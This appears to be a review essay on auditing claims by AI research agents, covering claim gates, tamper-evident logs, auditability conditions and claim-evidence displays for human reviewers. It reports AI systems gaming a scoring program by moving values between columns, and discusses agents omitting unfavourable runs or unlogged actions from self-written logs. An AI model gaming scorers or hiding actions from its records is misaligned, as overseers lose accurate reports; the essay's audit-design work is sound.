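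A rate below 40% is surprising for a system whose gate requires support for every claim. The paper attributes it to the extraction step, which also picks up implicit and very broad statements and so lowers the rate for every system. That may be part of the reason, but the gate applies to the claims in the graph, and the writing model may add statements that were never there. The model that inspects the graph may also be more lenient than the one that judges the finished paper. The results do not show how much each of these contributes, so they give little idea of how well the gate works. EviGraph also reviews the manuscript after writing, but on these figures the review missed most of the statements that the evaluation counted as unsupported.

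It is also unclear which parts of EviGraph produce its advantage, because its developers did not test it with the gate or the repair loop switched off. They argued that the parts depend on each other too closely for such a test to be easy to interpret.

### XCIENTIST: claiming no more than the comparison tested

A claim can have real evidence and still go beyond the experiment. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines "claim drift" as an unresolved mismatch between an accepted claim and its sources, code or experiments. For each proposed idea, the paper's system, XCIENTIST, writes a contract specifying the baseline, the changes to test and the files the experiment must produce.

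XCIENTIST may credit one part of a new method with an improvement only after running the method with and without that part under matching conditions. Even if the part can be switched off, the conclusion can cover only the complete method until that comparison has been run. The system's three test projects show how the experiments limited the conclusions.

| Project | Result | What it supports | What it does not support |
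|---|---|---|---|
| Memory for AI agents | Answer quality (F1) rose from 0.306 to 0.391 with 64% fewer tokens | The complete system did better on this test | A particular part caused the gain, since some parts had no separate test |
| Traffic forecasting | Average error fell from 1.588 to 1.556 | Better forecasts on this dataset | Better traffic forecasts in general |
| Solving heat equations | Lowest average error on two of three benchmarks | An advantage on those two | An advantage on heat equations in general |

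The traffic project also shows why the code has to be compared with the plan. The plan was to add corrections to an existing model's forecasts. The first version replaced that model instead, so its score did not show whether adding corrections would help. Later versions restored the original model.

A later test in the same project found that removing one filter changed the average error by only 0.0019, and the system replaced the filter. The evidence for the replacement is only somewhat better. Removing it raised the error by 0.0042, although it also made forecasts worse when much of the input was missing.

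#### Mismatched and unverifiable claims

Wang and colleagues audited claims from XCIENTIST and three other systems. Depending on the claim, they checked whether the cited source supported the idea, the code implemented it, or the experiment supported the conclusion. Their "claim drift rate" is the share of checked claims that the auditor either confirmed as mismatches or could not verify. XCIENTIST's rate ranged from 3.6% to 16.7%, depending on the project and the type of check, and was lower than the other systems' rates in all nine comparisons.

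The name "drift" is misleading because most of the cases labeled drift are cases of missing evidence. EvoScientist, for example, had a drift rate of 88.9% in one category but no confirmed mismatches there.

| System | Checks | Confirmed mismatches | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCIENTIST | 362 | 3 (0.8%) | 26 (7.2%) |
| EvoScientist | 111 | 1 (0.9%) | 56 (50.5%) |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 6 (5.4%) | 65 (58.6%) |
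| AI-Scientist-v2 | 122 | 7 (5.7%) | 51 (41.8%) |

XCIENTIST and EvoScientist do equally well when only confirmed mismatches are counted. Wang and colleagues then had a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, search more widely for evidence on the 198 unverifiable cases, and it found support for 135 of them (68%). So a gate that blocks everything it cannot verify would have held back many supported claims unless someone had looked for the missing records.

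The wider search found one more mismatch for XCIENTIST and 34 more for the other systems. Combined with the earlier counts, the totals are 4 mismatches in 362 checks (1.1%) for XCIENTIST and 48 in 344 (14%) for the others. These totals are better evidence for XCIENTIST than the headline rates, though its developers ran the whole comparison and each system was making different claims. The developers did not test which part of XCIENTIST caused the difference.

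### Who judges the claims

A gate is only as reliable as the judgement of whether a claim has support. If the same model writes the claim and makes that judgement, it may repeat its own mistake. The five systems separate writing from judging to different degrees.

| System | Who judges the claims | What people checked |
|---|---|---|
| ResearchLoop | A script, using gates that people write | No labels in the 16-task study |
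| ARIS | A second model, by default from a different family | No measured results |
| ScientistOne | Gemini models, which also wrote the papers | All flagged cases in three of the four audit checks, and a sample in the fourth |
| EviGraph | Language models | No labels in the main results |
| XCIENTIST | Separate AI validators during the research and an automatic audit afterwards | 20 of the 706 audit results |

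ARIS recommends models from different families but doesn't require them. Its list of components shows no reviewer for the result-to-claim audit, so the model that did the research appears to grade its own results at that stage. Yang and colleagues have outlined an experiment to test an assumption that ARIS's design depends on. It would compare self-review with review by the same model or a different one, using at least 12 draft papers and three human raters who do not know which arrangement they are rating.

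The ScientistOne audit shows that a model's judgement can be unreliable. In one task, three systems used the same trick to raise their scores, moving values between columns in a way the scoring program didn't detect. Gemini judged each submission five times, and a violation counted only if at least three of the judgements found it. AI-Researcher's submission was flagged at least three times, but DeepScientist's was flagged twice and ScientistOne's once, so the results table shows no violations for either of them. Meng and colleagues disclose this. Counting the trick wherever it occurred would give ScientistOne one violation in 15 papers, the same as AI-Researcher.

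The human checks in the XCIENTIST study were useful but covered only 20 selected results. Reviewers kept the automatic label for 14 and changed the other six to "supported". For five of those six, they had found records that the automatic audit lacked. ResearchLoop's developers used the official tests from SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, which check whether code works, not whether an agent's claims have support. A coding agent passed the tests on 24 of 50 steps with ResearchLoop, compared with 7 without it.

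Meng and colleagues could reproduce the main score in 5 of 12 papers by AutoResearchClaw, and EviGraph's developers found that 53% of the values AutoResearchClaw reported matched its records. The tasks, models and measures differed, and both teams were promoting competing systems. Still, both results suggest that a large share of the numbers in AutoResearchClaw's papers should be checked before going into a ledger.

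None of these studies had people check a random sample of the claims that a gate had let through. Meng and colleagues confirmed the failures their audit flagged but did not estimate how many it missed, and missed failures are the ones that reach readers. Checking even 100 randomly chosen admitted claims would help. If none were faulty, the true share of faulty claims would probably be below about 3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). The checkers would need the original logs and sources, and should not see the gate's decision first.

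## Who writes the records, and what they can prove

A gate can check a claim against an experiment's log, but the agent that ran the experiment often writes that log too. Two properties of the log then matter: integrity, meaning that nobody has altered its entries, and completeness, meaning that it contains every relevant event. Cryptography can provide good evidence of integrity, but evidence of completeness has to come from outside the log.

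### A log with three entries

Suppose an agent runs a model on a benchmark four times. It logs scores of 61%, 62% and 63%, but leaves out a run that scored 48%. The log is append-only, so its rules allow new entries but no changes to old ones. Anyone with access to the file could still break this rule, so designers add hash chains, signatures and outside checkpoints.

*The evidence.\* Family* (Msebenzi, 2026) describes how to build such a log for agent actions. It is an individual Internet-Draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards but has not endorsed the draft. The July 2026 version expires on 29 January 2027.

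In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. For the three logged runs:

h₀ = hash(format version, session identifier, "genesis")

h₁ = hash(run 1: 61%, h₀)

h₂ = hash(run 2: 62%, h₁)

h₃ = hash(run 3: 63%, h₂)

If somebody changes 61% to 65%, h₁ changes and no longer matches the value stored in the second entry. The operator also signs each entry with a private key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. A checkpoint is a signed note of the number of entries and the last hash, here 3 and h₃. An outside checkpoint is one that somebody other than the operator keeps a copy of. The table assumes they received the copy after the third entry and before any tampering.

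| What happens | Hash chain alone | With signatures | With an outside checkpoint as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody edits entry 1 and nothing else | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| An outsider edits entry 1 and recalculates the later hashes | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| The operator edits entry 1, recalculates and signs again | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Somebody deletes entry 3 | Missed | Missed | Detected |
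| The agent never logs the 48% run | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Msebenzi requires that a reader can tell from the records alone if any record has been removed. Its construction doesn't achieve this for the last record, because the earlier entries still form a valid chain without it and the draft makes checkpoints optional. A checkpoint kept in the same file offers little protection against the operator, who can sign a new one.

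None of these tools reveals the 48% run, because the three entries don't depend on it. The draft requires software to log actions that failed, timed out or were blocked, since a log of successes alone can't show whether a gate ever stopped anything. But someone checking the log can't tell whether the software logged them all. Msebenzi also warns that an operator can sign a false entry, and that a public copy of the last hash shows only that somebody deposited it.

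### Four things to fix before a verdict

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, asks what it takes to check a company's statement that "a person approves every external email". Zhao adapts a practice from professional auditing, in which, before accepting a job, auditors ask whether suitable criteria exist and whether they can obtain the evidence. In Zhao's account, a claim about an agent is auditable if four things are specified before anyone reaches a verdict.

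| What to specify | In the email example |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | P-7, version 3: a signed-in person must approve each external email with an attachment before the agent sends it. The approval names the recipient and the attachment's hash |
| Actions and period | Emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the company, 1–31 March 2026 |
| Obtainable records and their writers | The agent's own log, the authorization server's log of approvals, and the mail gateway's log of deliveries |
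| Decision rule | The conditions for each of the three verdicts below |

The resulting claim is that every such email in March met version 3 of P-7. This is narrower than the company's statement because it leaves out emails without attachments and allows one approval to cover several documents for the same recipient. Anyone reporting the verdict should quote the narrower claim.

The decision rule has three possible verdicts:

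- Contradicted: the records show that an authentic action covered by the claim broke the policy. If the violation is a missing approval, the log that should contain the approval must be complete for the relevant period.
- Supported: there is evidence that the records captured every action covered by the claim, and each action followed the policy.
- Undecidable: the records establish neither, and the auditor names the missing record.

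These verdicts resemble the usual evidence labels, but "supported" is harder to earn here because the claim covers every email in the month.

### One claim, five evidence states

Zhao works through the claim with records constructed for teaching.

| State | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent's settings allow email to any address and include an approval step | March claim undecidable, because settings don't show what the agent sent |
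| B: email tx-19 | All three logs agree on the recipient and attachment, and a person approved the email before delivery | This email met the policy, but the others still need checking |
| C: email tx-23 | The agent logged a confirmation in its chat interface, the gateway delivered the email, and the server's complete log contains no approval | March claim contradicted |
| D: email tx-31 | The agent's entry names no approval, and the server's log for that hour is lost | This email undecidable |
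| E: a fourth email | The agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails, while the gateway shows four | This email undecidable |

In state C, the user may well have wanted the agent to send the email. The verdict shows only that the company's policy required an approval on the authorization server and that there wasn't one. Zhao cites AIMS, a September 2026 draft under which a confirmation in an agent's interface is not an authorization by itself. An IETF working group is developing AIMS, but the draft is unfinished and creates no legal duty.

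State D looks similar because no approval is on file, but the approval may have been in the lost log. Zhao treats the loss as a separate record-keeping fault. This is fair to an honest operator, but a dishonest one could change a claim from "contradicted" to "undecidable" by discarding the relevant log. A gate that blocks undecidable claims would at least remove the incentive to do so.

In state E, the agent may have sent the fourth email without logging it, or a person may have used the same account. The gateway's log records the email but not who sent it. A record of which program sent each message could show whether the agent did.

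### The argument that support needs outside records

Zhao proves three limits on what an auditor can conclude, under a model with these assumptions:

- The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own records. It may leave out an action but never records one it didn't take.
- Independent writers, such as a gateway that another team runs, accurately record what passes through them. The audited party can't alter or forge their records.
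- If an independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the account holder gave it.
- A complete record contains every event of its kind in the period.

A decision rule is sound if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one. Suppose two possible histories would leave the same records, and the claim is true in one and false in the other. The rule must return the same verdict for both, so the only sound verdict is "undecidable". To show that a condition is necessary for support, Zhao starts from a history in which the claim is true and constructs a second one in which it is false.

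| Condition | The second history if the condition is not met |
|---|---|
| Coverage: independent evidence rules out an unrecorded violation | The agent sent another email without approval and didn't log it |
| Authorization: independent records show that a person approved this recipient and attachment | Nobody gave the approval, but the agent's log contains the same confirmation |
| Completeness: somebody checks for missing events as well as altered ones | The agent sent an unlogged email, and every signature and checkpoint on the logged entries is still valid |

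The completeness result follows directly from the coverage result, but I state it separately because companies offer signed logs as audit trails. Zhao cites *Hearsay*, a preprint in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log an agent's software keeps about itself. A hash chain flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

A claim that every email was approved is much easier to contradict than to support. One email with no approval in a complete server log contradicts it, but supporting it requires evidence about every email that might exist.

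Real agents can also record actions they never took, which the model rules out. Allowing this would only add possible histories, so the arguments against support would still hold. A contradiction based on the agent's own entry would be less secure, because the entry might be false. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient. For example, an email that bypasses the gateway would not appear in the gateway's log.

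Prevention can sometimes replace a second log. If the gateway refuses every email without a valid approval and the agent has no other way to send email, the agent can't send an unapproved one. Zhao recommends this check but has not tested the method as a whole. Testing it would mean planting known violations, removing some of the records, then counting the wrong verdicts and timing each check.

The same reasoning applies to the benchmark log. To support the claim that the log lists every March run, the team could compare it with the usage records of the company that hosts M. Those records might show enough requests for four runs but not which requests belonged to the benchmark, so somebody would still have to match requests to runs.

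### Attaching limits to each piece of evidence

Readers may assume that a valid signature in a ledger proves more than it does. In *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, Brömme (2026) proposes recording an "evidence claim" that states how far each record can be trusted. The claim has six parts, illustrated here with the paper's example of a human approval.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Event | Approval ae-0042 |
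| Property | Evidence that somebody recorded an approval |
| Mechanism | A signed record, a reference to the previous record, and a hash kept outside the system |
| Assumptions | The approver's key was valid, the logging path worked, and the approver's role record and the policy version are available |
| Limitation | Doesn't show that the approval was authorized, wise or legally sufficient |
| Threat covered | Somebody later denies or alters the approval |

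The limitation field is the most useful addition to a claim ledger. It would keep readers from misreading Kumar and colleagues' label "verified". Brömme has not tested the model, which still lacks rules for combining evidence claims or handling conflicts between them.

The model also includes a simple measure of missing events:

C = M ÷ N

C is M ÷ N, where M is the number of required events that have a valid record and N is the number expected. If the evaluation plan called for four runs and the log has valid records of three, C is 0.75. The team must take N from the plan, because counting the runs in the log would give 3 ÷ 3 = 1. Even a score of 1 doesn't prove that the log is complete, since an unplanned fifth run would not be counted in M or N.

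Brömme also separates the people and programs that keep the evidence from those whose work it describes, much as Assay prevents an agent from approving its own claim. An AI system that audits the records may also make mistakes or have been tampered with. Brömme proposes separate signing keys and regular human checks of a sample as safeguards, but leaves open whether keeping evidence about the auditor solves this problem or only moves it up a level.

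### What to keep when somebody acts on an unsettled claim

Sometimes a team has to decide before the evidence is clear. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, points out that organisations usually keep the evidence and the outcome but often lose the step between them. Later readers then give the outcome too much weight, for example by reading "accepted" as "true".

A sufficient record is accurate and lets a reader explain the decision, see what it may be relied on for, work it out again, and challenge it, using only the record and the items it cites. Brandes derives ten questions from these four uses. The answers below are invented examples for claim C1, that M solves 62% of B, after a rerun got 55%.

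| Question | Answer for C1 |
|---|---|
| What did somebody assert, and who? | The report's author asserts C1 |
| Why wasn't it already settled? | The rerun got 55% |
| What material did the decision use? | Both logs and both settings files |
| Who decided? | The head of evaluation |
| Which rule applied, and how? | Prefer runs with the benchmark's official settings; only the first run used them |
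| What status resulted, where and for how long? | Accepted for the June report, until M or B changes |
| What does the status not establish? | That the answer key is right |
| What must stay true? | The official settings remain the same |
| Can somebody work the decision out again? | Yes, by comparing the settings files with the official ones |
| How can somebody challenge it? | By sending contrary evidence to a second reviewer |

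A program can check whether a record has the required form and whether its dates and references agree. A reader has to judge whether the answers are specific enough, and checking whether they are true requires evidence from outside the record. A sufficient record may still describe a wrong decision, in which case it is useful because it helps others find the mistake.

Brandes planted 164 defects, one at a time, in three invented records. A format check caught the 51 in which a required section was missing and none of the other 113. The proportion depends on which defects Brandes chose to plant, so it doesn't predict how many faults a format check would catch in practice. Three more checks caught the rest, as designed, but all four accepted a false record that turned a dissenting vote into agreement.

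Real records can also have fields that are filled in but lack the required information. Brandes examined 25 statements from a public EU database in which online platforms explained why they had restricted content. In 18, no free text explained why the content fell under the rule. One platform had entered the French word for "empty" in the required field for the facts. A language model graded the statements and Brandes checked the grades, but no independent person did. A ledger that requires a reason for every decision will probably contain some entries like these.

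### AIREP and PAC-2026

Two protocols from 2026 turn some of these distinctions into file formats and checks. Abak (2026), in *AIREP*, covers individual decisions by running AI systems. Suppose a supervising program decides to stop the agent's benchmark runs. AIREP uses a separate type of record for each stage:

- Decision: the program decided to stop the runs.
- Control: somebody sent the instruction, or the agent's software received it.
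- Execution: the software reports that it carried out the stop, failed or suppressed it.
- Effect: an observer reports whether the runs stopped.

No record counts as evidence that the next stage happened. If the Execution record is missing, AIREP reports it as missing instead of assuming success or failure. It also compares the hash of the authorized action with the hash of the action reported as executed.

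AIREP also has three levels of assurance, none of which shows that the reported event happened. "Core" means that a record's format and hashes are consistent, but a forged record could also meet this level. "Authenticated" adds a signature from a key that the verifier accepts. "Witnessed" adds a recent checkpoint signed by an accepted independent party, which would reveal if somebody had deleted the last of our three entries.

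Tiltack, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable*, present PAC-2026, a research protocol for publishing AI-assisted work. It addresses the case where a person approves a text, somebody changes an important sentence, and the old approval stays attached. PAC-2026 issues a permit for one exact version, and the permit works only once. The version must pass six checks:

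- The required evidence is linked to the claims.
- The required runs and their files are listed, or their absence is stated.
- The text discloses what was measured and what was not.
- An authorized person approved this exact version.
- The version readers see matches the approved record.
- The plan for recording later challenges and corrections is in place.

A strong result on one check can't make up for a failure on another. A statement that nobody measured something can pass the disclosure check, because that check tests whether the statement is honest about the measurement, not what the result was.

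| | AIREP | PAC-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | A decision by an AI system and what followed | One exact version of a publication |
| What it verifies | Hashes, signatures and links between records; with a witness, that nobody has cut entries from the log up to the checkpoint | That this version passed all six checks and that its permit has not been used before |
| What it does not establish | That reported events happened, that the records are complete, or that the system complies with the law | That the claims are true or scientifically valid, that readers understand them, or that the later history is complete |
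| Testing by outsiders | One program that writes records and one that verifies them, for different versions | No independent implementation |

After publication, PAC-2026 adds challenges, corrections and withdrawals to the history without overwriting earlier entries. But if somebody withholds a later challenge, a history that ends at "published" still passes the check. This is the same problem as the deleted third entry, and PAC-2026, unlike AIREP, has no witness for the latest entry.

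Tiltack and colleagues used software to explore 110,764 states of ten small models of the protocol and found no broken rules. They also ran 76 deliberately unsafe versions, all of which produced the expected faults. These results are good evidence about the models, but they don't cover a full working system. The search for such errors has been worthwhile, since an earlier version had accepted proof of a human approval dated before the person made the decision.

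A protocol can also attach a mistaken approval to exactly the right text. Tiltack and colleagues cite a separate study in which a checker in a live system accepted 291 of 302 answers labelled unsupported.

An outside developer's verifier for AIREP matched 17 of 18 expected results, and Abak attributes the mismatch to an error in the test package. But nobody outside the project has yet tested a program that writes records and a verifier together on the same version.

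### The logging duty in Article 12

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. According to Zhao, the duty applies from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I. A system that decides who gets public benefits, like the one in Moghaddam's example, would probably be high-risk, but a tool for writing research reports usually wouldn't be.

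Zhao points out that Article 12 doesn't say which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. A company could therefore have automatic logs and still be unable to show that a person approved every external email. Abak states that AIREP records do not by themselves establish compliance with the article.

Technical standards may add some of the missing detail. In September 2026, an international standard on AI logging (ISO/IEC 24970) was at the final-draft stage, and a European one (prEN 18229-1) was awaiting approval. The AIMS draft already lists seven minimum fields for an audit record, but they don't include details such as an email's recipient, so a log with only those fields couldn't show whether an email went to the person named in the approval.

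Zhao recommends that future guidance name a second writer for every type of action with serious consequences, and that operators regularly compare the two sets of records. The second record should contain only what the decision rule needs, because it may hold personal data. For the fourth email, one extra field in the gateway's log identifying the program that sent it might have been enough.

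## Showing claims and evidence to human reviewers

Logs and signatures affect a decision only if the person making it can find the relevant entry. A reviewer checking claim C1, that model M solves 62% of benchmark B, should be able to do four things without reading the whole log.

| Task | For C1 |
|---|---|
| Go from the claim to the exact evidence | Open the line of the evaluation log that gives 62% |
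| See evidence against the claim | See the rerun that got 55% in the same view |
| See which checks are missing | See that nobody has checked the answer key |
| Tell records from interpretation | See that a program copied the log line, but a language model judged that it supports C1 |

An ordinary citation helps with the first task at most, and it often points to a whole document rather than a specific line. The last task is easy to overlook because a link that a model guessed looks the same on screen as one that a program recorded.

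### How LEDGER builds its graph

*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a program that runs alongside an AI agent and turns the session into a three-layer graph for reviewers. The prototype works with the coding agent Codex. The program covers one session at a time, so it doesn't follow a claim's status over months as a claim ledger would.

| Layer | Content | Who builds it |
|---|---|---|
| Trace records | Messages, commands, outputs and times, with links to the original transcript | A program that follows fixed rules |
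| Evidence nodes | One piece of work, such as a command with its output, or one object, such as a file, table or plot | A language model |
| Workflow nodes | A phase of the task: context, plan, inspect, execute, validate or claim | A language model |

The model also adds six types of link. The examples apply them to a task in which an agent analyses air-quality data.

| Link | Meaning | Example |
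|---|---|---|
| Frames | A requirement or plan sets the context for later work | The request for hourly averages frames the analysis plan |
| Uses | A piece of work takes something as input | The script uses the data file |
| Produces | A piece of work creates or changes something | The script produces the hourly table |
| Informs | A result shapes a later decision | A preview of the file informs the cleaning plan |
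| Checked by | A later step tests a change or result | A preview command checks the finished table |
| Supports | Evidence justifies a claim or choice | The hourly table supports the reported daily pattern |

None of LEDGER's six link types means "contradicts", although argument graphs usually have such a link. If an agent reran benchmark B in the same session and got 55%, LEDGER could connect the rerun to C1 as a check, but the link type wouldn't show that the rerun contradicted the claim. Missing checks are also hard to spot, because a result with no "checked by" link may be untested, or the model may have overlooked the test. Kim and colleagues list better marking of unsupported claims and unchecked results as future work.

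### One finding traced back to the data

In the air-quality case, the agent received a file of hourly sensor readings. It had to clean the data, average each pollutant by hour of the day, and report when each one peaked. A reviewer who doubts the reported daily pattern can work backwards:

1. The final claim leads to the report, the hourly table and the plot.
2. The table and plot lead to the successful run of the analysis script.
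3. That run leads to a repair and, before it, a failed run. The first version of the script needed an optional software package that wasn't available.
4. The script leads to the cleaning plan, which the agent wrote after previewing the file, counting its rows and looking at its last lines.
5. Those steps lead to the original data file.

The most likely serious error in this task is treating the file's markers for missing readings as measurements during cleaning, which would make the averages wrong but might still produce a convincing plot. LEDGER places a table of missing values next to the results, so a reviewer can see whether the agent dealt with them. The path only establishes that the script produced the table. To check the averages, the reviewer still has to read the script or recalculate a few values.

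In the second case, the agent added a function to NetworkX, a software library for working with networks, and its tests passed. It then checked how similar functions deal with missing nodes, added a safeguard, and wrote another test. In its final message, the agent mentions one passing test run, but the graph shows which test covered which behaviour.

#### What two cases can show

The trace records are the most reliable part of LEDGER, because fixed rules copy them from the transcript and flag any lines the program doesn't recognise. Everything built on them is a model's interpretation, which Kim and colleagues say can be incomplete, unstable or wrong. The dashboard therefore lets reviewers inspect the original records and the steps used to build the graph. This helps them check a link they suspect is wrong, but gives them no reason to suspect that a link is missing.

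The two cases show that LEDGER can produce a usable path from a claim to its source in real sessions. They don't show how often the links are right or whether the same session would produce the same graph again. Kim and colleagues picked the tasks and examined the graphs themselves, and both sessions ended well. Nobody compared the time spent examining the graphs with the time needed to read the transcript, or planted a false claim to see whether a reviewer would catch it.

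### Two displays for checking claims against outside sources

LEDGER traces a claim to the agent's own work. Two other tools look for outside evidence and show it claim by claim. *FACTS & EVIDENCE* (Boonsanong, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that checks any text with a web search. *SciTrue* (Tan, Li and Gahegan, 2026) describes one that checks a single scientific claim against published papers.

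| | Facts & Evidence | SciTrue |
|---|---|---|
| Overview | The text, with each sentence in red, orange or green | A summary with citations and a verdict from "fully" to "not" supported |
| Evidence for each small claim | Passages from several web pages | The relevant sentence and its paragraph |
| Judgement | "Supported", "not supported" or "irrelevant" for each passage, with the model's reason | Full or conditional support or refutation, with the assumptions behind it |
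| About the source | Type, such as news, blog or government site | Authors, journal, citation count, and whether the passage is a main finding, background or a limitation |

SciTrue's display is better suited to research claims because it shows the conditions under which a study supports a claim. If the support holds only in mice, the reader sees that restriction next to the evidence.

The colours in Facts & Evidence are easier to scan but hide a lot. The tool calculates a credibility score as follows:

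credibility = passages that support the claim ÷ all passages found

For a sentence with one claim and three passages, the formula gives these results:

| Judgements on the three passages | Score | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Two supported, one not supported | 0.67 | Green |
| One supported, two irrelevant | 0.33 | Orange |
| Three not supported | 0 | Red |
| Three irrelevant | 0 | Red |

A green sentence can therefore have evidence against it, and a sentence may be red only because the search found nothing useful. Readers can also untick passages or whole types of source and see the score change. This makes sense for excluding blogs from a medical question, but unticking the one contrary passage in the first row would raise the score to 1.

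#### What the evaluations measured

Boonsanong and colleagues tested how well the software finds false sentences in AI-written answers that people had already labelled. With the best of four retrieval methods, F1 was 0.84 on ChatGPT text and 0.87 on Llama 2 text. Of the 30 wrong predictions they examined, about half came from poor evidence, a quarter from badly extracted claims and a fifth from wrong judgements. In one example, a claim about Java tea was matched with a passage about black tea. Anyone who opened that passage would notice the problem, which is a good reason to show the passage along with the score. But the experiments don't measure how often users open passages or notice such mistakes.

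In the SciTrue evaluation, two annotators with science degrees judged about 300 attributions from each of three systems, covering 60 claims.

| Share rated correct | SciTrue | GPT-4o with search | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cited article contains the statement | 96.7% | 74.8% | 81.0% |
| Context and assumptions | 95.3% | 54.8% | 51.4% |
| Citation counts and journal impact | 92.8% | 5.6% | 7.5% |

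The first row is the most informative because a "no" to that question on the rating form automatically gave a "no" on the other two questions, so one bad citation counted three times. SciTrue also searches an academic database that supplies citation counts, while the other two systems often cited blogs and news sites.

These ratings are good evidence that SciTrue's links were more accurate than those of its two rivals. They don't show whether its display helps readers find the remaining errors, because Tan and colleagues didn't compare it with a plainer display of the same evidence.

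### Support, visibility and recoverability

A display that works today can still fail at an audit next year. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (Ozturk and Aydiner, 2026) proposes a format for recording the basis of an AI answer and separates three properties that a citation can seem to provide together.

| Property | Question about C1 | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Claim support | Does the log establish the 62%? | The log belongs to another model |
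| Evidence visibility | Can the reviewer open the right version of the log at the right place? | The link leads to a folder of 400 logs |
| Evidence recoverability | Can the reviewer still recover that evidence after an update? | Somebody has overwritten the log |

Two proposed tests of recoverability are restoration and re-derivation. Restoration means retrieving the original file and confirming its version and hash. Re-derivation means repeating the original search with the original settings and getting the same evidence. A system that kept the files but replaced its search index could pass the restoration test and fail the re-derivation test.

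The model also affects how a display should report support. Suppose a report has 100 claims, a reviewer can assess the evidence for 60 of them, and 54 of those are fully supported. The support rate is then 54% across all claims, but 90% across those with assessable evidence. Ozturk and Aydiner use the first figure as their main measure so that a system can't improve its score by leaving evidence out. If a measurement is unavailable, the record must give the reason instead of a zero, which a reader could mistake for a bad result.

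#### Negative results

Ozturk and Aydiner work for the organisation that develops the system they tested, and nobody outside it has repeated the tests. They are unusually open about what failed.

One method scored support by how many words a claim shared with its evidence. It gave contradicted claims a higher average score (0.89) than supported ones (0.78). A claim that changes "62%" to "26%" can still share its other words with the passage that disproves it, so the two can look like a close match. A display that ranks evidence by shared words could show that passage first, as support.

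A separate contradiction detector found 52 of 59 contradictions in artificial examples but did much worse on answers from a live system. There, the broader of two versions caught 33 of 59 answers with invented content and wrongly flagged 46 of 137 clean ones.

The software can also lose text between the search and the model. In 221 test cases, the search selected text containing the answer, but in 118 of them (53%) the software cut that text before the model received it. A repair kept the text in all 221 cases, although this doesn't show that the answers improved. A display that lists search results as the basis of an answer could therefore include passages the model never received.

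A real production record also failed three of six checks, including content integrity. It passed one, and the verifier couldn't measure the other two. In one of two further experiments on how a model takes in knowledge, a model whose weights were adjusted for a selected source answered none of 15 questions correctly. In the other, enlarging a model appeared to raise its score from 8.0% to 8.8%, but the scoring program was faulty and the original answers were gone, so nobody could rescore them.

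The human ratings of claim support and both recoverability tests are still only proposals. The three-way distinction is useful on its own, but these results don't show that the system reliably achieves any of the three properties.

### Whether displays help people catch errors

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of a claim-level display covered here. It splits both an AI answer and the source papers into claims and matches them. Clicking a claim in the answer brings up the matching claim and evidence from the papers. Red cards list relevant claims that the answer left out, which ordinary citations can't show.

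The 26 participants, researchers and engineers at NASA, each edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words. One draft compared four papers on Mars missions, and the other defended one of those papers against criticism. Each participant used PaperTrail for one draft and ordinary source links for the other. The suggested time was about 20 minutes per task.

| Measure | Source links | PaperTrail | Statistically significant |
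|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the language model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | Yes (p = 0.015) |
| Similarity of the final text to the AI draft (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | No (p = 0.31) |
| Confidence in the edits and final text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | No (p = 0.53) |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 | Yes (p = 0.026) |

PaperTrail made people trust the model less, but they kept just as much of its text. More than half of the participants mentioned the lack of time, and one said the time limit made them depend on the AI more. New questions also took about 90 seconds to answer, and some participants found the screen cluttered. A faster tool might do better with people who have time to learn it, although reviewers with hundreds of flagged claims will often be in a hurry too.

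This study can't establish whether PaperTrail improves error detection. The similarity score counts changed words, so replacing "increases" with "decreases" could correct a serious mistake but barely change the score. Lower trust isn't necessarily an improvement, since some of the model's claims were presumably right. To test error detection, researchers would have to plant errors and measure how many of them people found, how many correct claims they rejected, and how long they took. Martin-Boyle and colleagues also excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished, including some who couldn't use the information because responses were slow, though such people would still be making decisions in everyday use.

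#### Sources and citations

Other studies tested simpler displays that attach sources to a whole answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) examined explanations, sources and inconsistencies in answers. Martin-Boyle and colleagues summarise this line of work as showing that sources made people less likely to accept wrong answers, while explanations made them more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. The effect of explanations matters for tools such as Facts & Evidence, which show a model's reasons next to the evidence. In a small first study, participants could also ask the chatbot follow-up questions. They changed their answer in only 3 of 47 cases, but their confidence went up in 19 and down in 8.

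Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. Citations raised trust even when they were random. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less, but participants chose whether to check, so some of those who did may already have been suspicious.

Expertise may not prevent false reliance. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports both effects in a study of 46 physicians, who each worked through 16 skin-disease questions, giving 736 paired decisions. The model's answer or its citations were wrong on some questions, which the invitation didn't mention. Including both kinds of error is a strength of the design because reviewers of a claim ledger will also encounter both.

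#### Confidence labels

The largest of these experiments suggests that a short label can influence people about as much as the answer does. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 US adults a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about a house plant, a physics problem or a drug dose. The answer was either right or wrong and came with a confidence indicator, source icons, both or neither. The whole study took participants about six and a half minutes on average.

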